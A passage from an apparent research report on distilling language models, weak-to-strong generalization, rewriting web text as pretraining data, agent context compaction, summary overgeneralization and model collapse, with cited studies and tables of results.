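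As the student grows and trains on more text, the part in brackets shrinks towards zero, and the student's loss approaches its teacher's. Taken literally, the formula implies that the student's loss always stays above the teacher's, because everything added to the teacher's loss is positive. In some of the runs, though, the student finished with a lower loss than its teacher.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how a student can surpass its teacher even without a structural advantage. In the paper's simplest case, teacher and student fit the same kind of linear model, and the student does best with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. With too many, its advantage over the teacher disappears, as Busbridge and colleagues also saw in language models. The student can do better only by copying the teacher incompletely, because with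 unlimited examples it would reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

### When a better teacher gives a worse student

A better teacher produces a better student up to a point. Beyond that point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. In the formula, *g* rises as the teacher's loss falls, and eventually it rises fast enough to outweigh the benefit of the better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that students matched their teachers' probabilities less closely as the teachers improved. They attribute this to a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the student's size and how well training can find a good solution.

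Earlier work had treated size as the main cause. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues made students by cutting parts out of small language models, then distilled the original models into them. The best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They then made students of about 3 billion parameters from larger models. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, a student of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 22.5 and a student of the 13-billion-parameter version scored 18.9, although the larger teacher did much better on the test than the smaller one.

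In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student over 50 billion tokens. Unlike the students in the scaling-law study, these could also learn from the real next token. Lu and Liu tried six ways of weighting the two signals and reported the best one for each teacher. The table shows how much the teacher changed the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with the same student trained without one.

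| Teacher's training text | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

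These gains are small. The student scored about 40% without a teacher, so an improvement of 1% is only 0.4 percentage points. Even so, a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved the student's score by 1.5%. The smallest teacher, trained on 30 billion tokens, was weaker than the student in every respect and still helped, but only when the teacher's probabilities had a low weight in training and the student learned mostly from real text.

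Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model helped most, improving the student by 4.3%. The benefit shrank as the teachers grew larger than the student, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved it by 2.8%. The same teacher had improved the student by 4.3% after training on only 30 billion tokens.

Benchmark accuracy was the noisiest of Lu and Liu's measures, but the same order appeared when they tested the student on text from unfamiliar sources. The larger teachers kept their advantage on new text from the training source. The capacity gap in this experiment therefore made a strong teacher less useful than a weaker one, but still better than none.

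These studies all used the teacher's full probabilities, which a customer of a closed model rarely gets. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less for students that learn from written text. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) gives some support to this by comparing students trained on recordings of other models working at a command line. DeepSeek-V3.2 was by far the hardest teacher to imitate, with a training loss of 0.183 against 0.063 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus, yet it produced the best student.

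### Counting the teacher's cost

Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's compute counts toward the total. Busbridge and colleagues add up the compute for three steps: training the student, computing the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and training the teacher. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter student learns from 100 billion tokens, and its 4-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 80 billion. Computing probabilities takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly six.

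| Cost | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Computing the teacher's probabilities | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the teacher | 19.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 33.2 × 10²⁰ |

For the same total, the student could have trained alone on about 550 billion tokens. That figure would fall to about 230 billion if the teacher already existed, and to 100 billion if someone had also stored the teacher's probabilities.

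Busbridge and colleagues used their law to find the best use of a given amount of compute. If a lab has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining always gives a better student. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary pretraining catches up. That threshold is higher for larger students. When all compute is counted, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because a large teacher takes a lot of compute to run over so much text.

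Lu and Liu's own figures are consistent with this. Their student reached about 40.7% accuracy with the equally trained teacher of the same size. Including the teacher, this took as much compute as training one such model alone on about 117 billion tokens. A model of that size trained alone on only 100 billion tokens scored 41.9%.

The first premise, that outputs transfer capability for less than it cost to create, therefore has the same limit in pretraining as in reinforcement learning, because the first model still costs as much as before. Rivals save money, and so do labs that also sell access to the teacher or distil it into a family of models. The compute threshold means that, for a student of a given size, a teacher helps a lab with little compute more than one with a lot, which fits Epoch AI's view that distillation mainly helps followers. But the law covers only pretraining loss, so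 it doesn't directly apply to skills that a teacher acquired through reinforcement learning.

### How imitation can beat every source

Suppose three teachers answer questions that each have one right and one wrong answer. Each teacher is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.7³, or 34.3%, of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single teacher. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

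A student trained on all three teachers' answers can reproduce this vote without anyone counting it. The student learns to give each answer a probability equal to the share of teachers who chose it. It is right 70% of the time if it picks answers at random with those probabilities, and 78.4% of the time if it always picks the most probable answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a general version in *Transcendence* (2024). If all the sources cover the same questions equally, a student that perfectly learns their average and samples from it in the normal way can't beat the best of them. It can at a low temperature, where it nearly always picks the most probable answer. A single source may be enough if its mistakes are random, because the right answer is then still the most probable.

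The researchers tested this with chess, training small models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where the low temperature led to much better moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they did find less variety in those games. They also caution that the effect comes from removing errors, and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

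In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three ways a student can surpass its sources, using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In the first test, the experts made independent mistakes. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied, so the right answer was usually the most common.

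Real non-experts often share a misconception, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. In the second test, the experts therefore wrote more about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Labs that merge specialists do something similar when they send each prompt to the specialist in that prompt's field.

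The third test used questions that no single expert could answer, such as what the capital of a person's home country is when one expert knows the country and another knows its capital. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to showing new knowledge, though every component was already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

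Learning from several rivals' models could therefore produce a student better than any of them, but the gain from voting depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

### Strong students of weak teachers

A student may also surpass its teacher because it learned more in its earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for the safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

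Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose a weak teacher scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%. If the same strong model scores 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

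Burns and colleagues explain that the weak teacher only needs to bring out abilities the strong model learned in pretraining. They warn that this may be artificially easy, because the pretraining text contained examples of people doing such tasks well. A later theoretical paper, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), also finds that pretraining is necessary. In its analysis, the student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the errors in the teacher's labels.

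One way to raise that limit is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity whether a label is correct. Students trained only on the labels this network predicted were correct performed nearly as well as students trained on correct labels, and each student could then be used to teach a stronger one. The method needs access to the teacher's internals, so a customer of a closed model couldn't use it.

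In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine Claude agents. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a test of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, and their work cost about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Even recovering the whole gap would only mean that the student had done as well as it could with correct labels.

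### Two ceilings and a way past one

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token, also has limits. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured them by distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into three smaller ones, with no reward for correct answers. Each student attempted every problem in three mathematics benchmarks up to 48 times, both before and after distillation. Some students answered directly, while others first reasoned at length.

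| Student | Correct per attempt, before → after | Solved at least once, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7% → 54.9% | 73.6% → 79.1% |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4% → 44.0% | 64.6% → 72.5% |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8% → 32.8% | 51.2% → 59.3% |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76.8% → 85.5% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |

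The teacher was correct in 59.5% of its direct attempts and 85.7% of its attempts with reasoning. Its accuracy was one limit on the students, and smaller students stayed further below it. The other limit was the share of problems a student could solve at least once before distillation. Its accuracy in a single attempt after distillation never exceeded that share.

That second ceiling is generous because it compares one attempt with as many as 48. The change in the share of problems solved at least once is more informative. It was usually small, and it was negative for two of the reasoning students. At most an eighth of a student's improvement came from problems it had never solved before. Distillation mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. One exception was AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, where the share of problems the 4-billion-parameter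 reasoning student solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

Part of the small reasoning students' shortfall came from unfinished answers, as many students kept writing until they reached the length limit. The correct value appeared in about 30% of the 1.7-billion-parameter student's unfinished answers, compared with 4% expected by chance, but the student rarely presented it as its answer. Once a student had written too long, the teacher's scores gave it almost no signal to stop, so a better training method might recover some of the lost accuracy.

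*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained students to surpass their teachers by adding information the teachers didn't provide. The method checks whether each of the student's answers is correct and estimates which changes to the student would earn more reward. It gives the teacher's score for a token more weight if following the teacher there would move the student in that direction, and less if it would move the student the opposite way.

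| Student and teacher | Student before | Plain on-policy distillation | Dr. OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B from 4B, mathematics | 22.6 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| 1.7B from 4B, code | 41.4 | 43.4 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| 4B from its reinforcement-trained copy, mathematics | 34.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| 4B base model from its reinforcement-trained copy, mathematics | 18.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 34.1 |

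Simply adding a reward to ordinary on-policy distillation raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics score only to 25.6, so how the reward and distillation are combined seems to matter. But the evidence that a smaller student can pass a larger teacher is fragile. Wang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported. The student passed its teacher at only one of the five settings they tried for how strongly the reward should change the weights. Their main comparison also has no run with reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't show how much the teacher contributed.

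The 4-billion-parameter teacher was also far from its own limit. Its mathematics score rose from 34.1 to 57.8 when it learned from a copy of itself that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

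## Summaries and rewritten text as training material

When a teacher model answers a question, it supplies both the content and the wording. A model can also rework a text someone else wrote, taking the facts from the source and supplying only the form. Summarising shortens the text. Rephrasing keeps the content and roughly the length but changes the wording or format, for example turning an article into questions and answers. Expanding adds explanations, examples or intermediate steps.

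Distillation instead aims to pass on what the teacher knows or can do, but in practice it overlaps with rewriting. If a model turns a web page that gives the year a bridge opened into a question and answer, the student learns the year from the page, but if the model also adds the engineer's name, the student learns that from the model. Expanding a text leaves the most room for such additions, and a model that writes a textbook chapter given only a topic is a teacher in the usual sense of distillation.

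Rewriting training text with a model mainly helps followers if it only passes on that model's knowledge, because a frontier lab has no better model to learn from. But if rewriting makes existing text easier to learn from, a frontier lab can use its current models to improve the next one.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what rewriting can add. Let *W* be some facts about the world, *D* a document and *R* a rewrite that depends only on the document. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *D*) is the number of bits the document reveals about those facts. Then:

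*I*(*W*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

A rewrite or summary of a document cannot contain more information about the world than the document does. If a document states which of eight equally likely days an event happened on, it provides 3 bits of information. A summary that states only whether the event happened in the first four days provides 1 bit, and rewriting that summary cannot restore the other 2.

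The proof is short, as Li, Sun and Deng (2026) show in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Together, the document and the rewrite reveal *I*(*W*; *D*) + *I*(*W*; *R* | *D*), where the second term is what the rewrite adds for someone who already has the document. That term is zero. Counting in the other order gives *I*(*W*; *R*) + *I*(*W*; *D* | *R*). The two totals are equal, so:

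*I*(*W*; *R*) = *I*(*W*; *D*) − *I*(*W*; *D* | *R*)

The subtracted term is what the rewrite left out, and it can't be negative.

Real rewriting models have also been trained on other documents. If *M* is the information a model already contains, the limit rises to *I*(*W*; *D*) + *I*(*W*; *M* | *D*). The second term is the information about *W* that is in the model but not in the document, so it measures how much distillation the rewriting could involve.

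*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inequality assumes a learner with unlimited compute, so rewriting without outside knowledge can still help a learner whose compute is limited. The statement "2,491 is the product of two primes" already determines both primes, so adding that they are 47 and 53 provides no new information in the inequality's sense, but it saves the learner the work of finding them. The paper's own example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess from the rules alone. The rules fit on a page, but they can't replace what the program learned through thousands of hours of computation.

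Computation doesn't always produce something worth learning, though. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. They compared three rules, whose programs were almost identical and took the same amount of compute to run. With the first rule, the model soon learned the little there was to learn. With the second, it made no progress because it couldn't distinguish the results from randomness. With the third, it kept improving throughout training.

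Rewriting can help a model trained with limited compute by removing noise, stating a rare fact in several ways, or spelling out steps that the source leaves implicit. Different kinds of rewriting seem to help with different skills. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, leaving out reformatted text lowered world-knowledge scores by 4.6%, while leaving out rephrased text lowered a language-understanding score by 4.0%. For medical text, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) attributes the benefit to the variety of contexts in which each medical term appears. Rephrasing 100,000 documents gave better results than the raw text, but with a million documents the advantage shrank, and one of two rewriters did worse than the raw text. This may be because more raw documents also provide more contexts.

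### From "Rephrasing the Web" to BeyondWeb

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) made rewriting a practical method for pretraining. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in four styles, including "like Wikipedia" and question-and-answer, then trained new models on equal amounts of raw and rewritten text. They kept the raw text so the models could still handle typos and untidy writing. The method made pretraining about three times faster.

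A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both raw and rewritten text averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, against 47.4% for a model trained on the raw text alone. Doubling the raw text didn't help. About two-fifths of the improvement came from a single test, TruthfulQA, so the gains were uneven.

According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI, several leading developers had adopted the method by 2025, including Moonshot for Kimi K2 and OpenAI for GPT-5. DatologyAI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60% web text and 40% text rewritten by its own method. After 23 billion tokens, the model matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a 7.7-fold speedup. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result. It also rewrote carefully selected pages, while the web text in the comparison had little filtering, so some of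 the speedup comes from choosing better sources.

The company's smaller experiments separate these effects better. Each 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens, about half of them good web text. The table shows what made up the other half.

| Other half of the training text | Average on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
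| Summaries of the same text | 46.7% |
| Textbook-style articles written from topics | 47.1% |
| Lower-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6% |
| The same good web text, rephrased | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rephrasing text already in the training data improved the model more than adding an equal amount of new text. Plain summaries worked almost as well as articles that a much larger model generated from topics, so the higher density of facts accounts for part of the benefit. But the rewriting models had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and some of their knowledge may have passed to the student models.

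### Which raw text, and which tests

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and AI-generated text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on raw web text. When there was a lot of training text, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds raw text reached the same loss as raw text 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Textbook-style text written from scratch did clearly worse on its own, and for small runs the best share of it was often under 5%.

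The raw text in that study was unfiltered, so it was easy to improve on. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses well-filtered raw text and still reports the same ranking at every scale tested. Rewritten text alone did worse than the best raw text, and a mixture of the two did better than either.

The form of the rewriting also matters. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Half was raw text from FineWeb-HQ, a collection of educational web pages, and half was a small model's rewrites of such pages.

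| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, raw only | 11.82 |
| With summaries | 13.01 |
| With Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best raw collection tested | 13.77 |
| With tutorials | 14.30 |
| With lists of common questions | 14.45 |
| With tables | 14.83 |
| With worked mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Training on summaries worked better than training on the text they were made from, but worse than training on DCLM. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether summaries beat raw text therefore comes from the choice of baseline, since DatologyAI compared its summaries with repeated text. The formats that beat DCLM reorganise a page into questions, steps or relations, which a plain paraphrase doesn't do.

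Some of the advantage of rewritten text may come from its resemblance to the tests. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text whose format matches the benchmarks. Training on tables raised a reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Raw text is better for ordinary language, and mixing it back in restored most of that ability.

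Variety in the rewritten text also mattered more than following the requested format. One rewriter, a Qwen model, followed the mathematics format every time, while another, SmolLM2, completed its solutions only 68% of the time. SmolLM2 still produced better training text, apparently because its outputs varied more. Of 1,000 Qwen outputs, 115 began with identical wording.

### Rewriting as the compute budget grows

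Rewritten text may help only small models, which would limit its value for training frontier models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated and paraphrased tokens became less valuable as models grew, in experiments with models of up to 600 million parameters. The fitted formula predicted that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

A larger experiment contradicts that prediction. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to small training runs and included the compute used for rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². They then trained 22-billion-parameter models with four different shares, and 32% worked best.

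One reason for the rise is that rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the new model grows, because the rewriter stays the same size. For each token and parameter, rewriting takes about two-thirds as much compute as training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a 32% share, rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter model. For a 200-million-parameter model, rewriting would take almost twice as much compute as training.

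The 22-billion-parameter model also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. The version trained only on raw text already beat the rewriter on 6 of them, so the rewrites explain only part of this result. Mixing in rewrites improved prediction on 14 of the 16. A third of the average improvement came from computer code. Code was scarce in the raw text but plentiful in the rewriter's own training data, so for code, at least, the rewriter was passing on knowledge it already had.

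A second experiment removed most of that advantage. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter once on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then taught it the task with 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. They trained a new model of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens plus the rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model reached a lower loss than the best model trained on raw text alone. Because the rewriter added almost no outside knowledge, this is good evidence that rewriting can make existing text easier to learn from, as Finzi and colleagues would expect. The benefit was smaller when the original text came from DCLM.

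A lab that runs out of good text and doesn't rewrite it has to repeat it, which works well at first. A token's second use is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token, according to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). The value falls to half after about 2.7 × (*D* / *N*)^0.24 passes, where *D* is the number of different tokens and *N* the number of parameters. For 5 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters, the formula gives about three passes. More repetition also began to harm the 3-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained on raw text at about that point. On question-answering tests, repeated raw text beat the mixture up to a budget of six passes.

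The compute used for rewriting could instead go toward training on more raw text. *RePro* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained partly on rewrites beat one trained longer on the best raw text with the same total compute.

Rewriting becomes more useful as compute grows and good text runs short, which is the situation the leading labs are in. This differs from the earlier results on learning a teacher's probabilities, where the benefit disappeared above a certain amount of compute. Still, a frontier training run uses more than a thousand times as much compute as 10²² operations, so applying the formula to one requires a large extrapolation.

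They also cast doubt on one part of Karpathy's staircase, the idea that developers need ever larger models to rewrite training text for the next ones. Kang and colleagues got no better text from a 70-billion-parameter rewriter than from an 8-billion-parameter one. For most prompts, Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit above 1 billion parameters. DatologyAI found diminishing returns above 3 billion. If a small model rewrites web pages as well as a large one, a more capable rewriter doesn't lead to a better next model, and the gain doesn't repeat with each generation. Harder material may still need stronger rewriters, since one prompt that required planning worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

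### Summaries that agents write for themselves

An agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, can accumulate more text than it can process at once. When this happens, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how well an agent can finish a task after its history is replaced with a summary. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, interrupted a successful run, and had one of twelve current models summarize the history in a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, but could take only as many actions as the original run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.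 The strict limit on actions probably explains some of the failures.

| Point of interruption | Web research | Programming | Programming with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A programming agent can reread much of its progress in files, but a web research agent's evidence exists only in its history, so the agent loses whatever the summary omits. Early in a programming task, the summary didn't help.

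*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage. The study gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing research papers, and varied how early they had to summarise. The timing made no measurable difference for two models that can process a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller limit, scored 0.38 on the research task when it summarised early and about 0.60 when it summarised later. These agents wrote summaries without a fixed length and kept their work on disk, which probably explains most of the difference between the studies.

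Working summaries can become training material too. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that changing only the model that writes the summaries had a large effect on coding results. It also describes training an agent to write better summaries by rewarding success at the whole task, though that reward comes long after the summary is written. *RECAP* (2026) describes a more direct signal, the KL divergence between the model's action distributions with the full history and with the summary, which is small when the summary is good. The method also trains the model working from the summary to act like the model with the full history. The same model is thus both teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the full history.

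### Accuracy and drift

A fluent summary can still overstate its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so most often, in 26% to 73% of cases.

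Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. The difference in frequency is smaller than that. If 20% of human-written summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

Newer models make a similar mistake. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found summaries that presented tentative evidence as settled, which led agents to stop too early. A student model trained on a summary without its source has no way to learn that a qualification is missing, but it might learn this if the raw text is kept in the training mixture.

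Longer inputs and freer instructions make errors more likely. Maini and colleagues limited each passage to 300 tokens because rewriting longer ones often lost information. A model asked to compress 96,000 tokens of an agent's history wrote short and inconsistent summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *DataOrchestra* (2026) reports that, in a check of 700,000 documents, a method that encourages free expansion lost facts and introduced errors more often than RePro, which trains its rewriter to be faithful.

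Repeated summarising adds to the losses. Salle and colleagues used one task with three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The first summary therefore lost about a third of the rules, while each later one lost only around 7% of those remaining. In real sessions with users, summaries omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Training successive models on each other's text carries a related risk, model collapse, in which accuracy and variety decline over generations.

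### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some labs show users only a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full reasoning private, partly to make copying harder for rivals. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1's student models on its full reasoning. Summaries are probably still somewhat useful for training, because they describe the general approach and come with a finished answer. But they are probably much less useful than the full reasoning, because they leave out most of the steps.

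## What is lost or passed on when models train on models

A model that trains on another model's text may lose rare knowledge, repeat its teacher's mistakes or pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on. People who argue that this kind of training degrades AI usually mean the loss of knowledge, which researchers call model collapse.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the next one's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

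The original data in this example follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. We draw 100 samples from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then draw 100 samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. Each fit represents a model trained only on its predecessor's output.

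The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fit is too narrow. With *n* samples:

expected new variance = (1 − 1 / *n*) × old variance

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). A few runs with unusually large variances raise this average, and about half of all runs end below 13%.

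Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance corrects the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed the corrected version, in which the expected variance stays constant but the variance in each run still tends to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

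Suresh and colleagues show that more data delays collapse, with the number of generations it takes growing roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million samples, the expected variance in the first example would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

Rare items disappear much sooner. A word that occurs once in a corpus of a million words gets a probability of one in a million. A new million-word sample has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and if it does, no later generation can recover the word. According to Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurred *m* times in the original corpus has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*m* / *k*) of surviving *k* generations. A word that occurred 1,000 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 generations.

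The only error in these examples is the chance variation in a finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues describe two more sources of error in real models. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Real models could therefore degrade much faster than the formulas imply.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The public debate about model collapse began with experiments in which synthetic text replaced the previous training data. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage in the dataset. The researchers trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations.

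Fine-tuning on real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training successive generations on generated text then raised perplexity again. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

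Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on that output plus the earlier data. They first pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset, as large as the original, for training the next model. Loss rose with every generation when the new dataset replaced the old data, but stayed the same or fell when it was added to the old data.

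They also proved the difference for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the first model's error, then after *n* generations:

error when replacing data = *E* × *n*

error when adding data = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and contributes 1/*i*² as much to the error. The table also includes a case where each generation replaces the old data with a larger dataset, equal in size to the accumulated one.

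| Generation | Replacing the data | Replacing it with a growing synthetic dataset | Adding to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Generating more text makes error grow more slowly, but only keeping the old data caps it. Even then, the error ends up 64% higher than the first model's. Keeping the old data also worked less well for images than for text. In a test on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the text test didn't start from human writing.

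### Which assumption fits real training

Much of the later disagreement comes from researchers defining collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any rise in loss, while others require loss to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One research team called that collapse, and another cited it as evidence against collapse.

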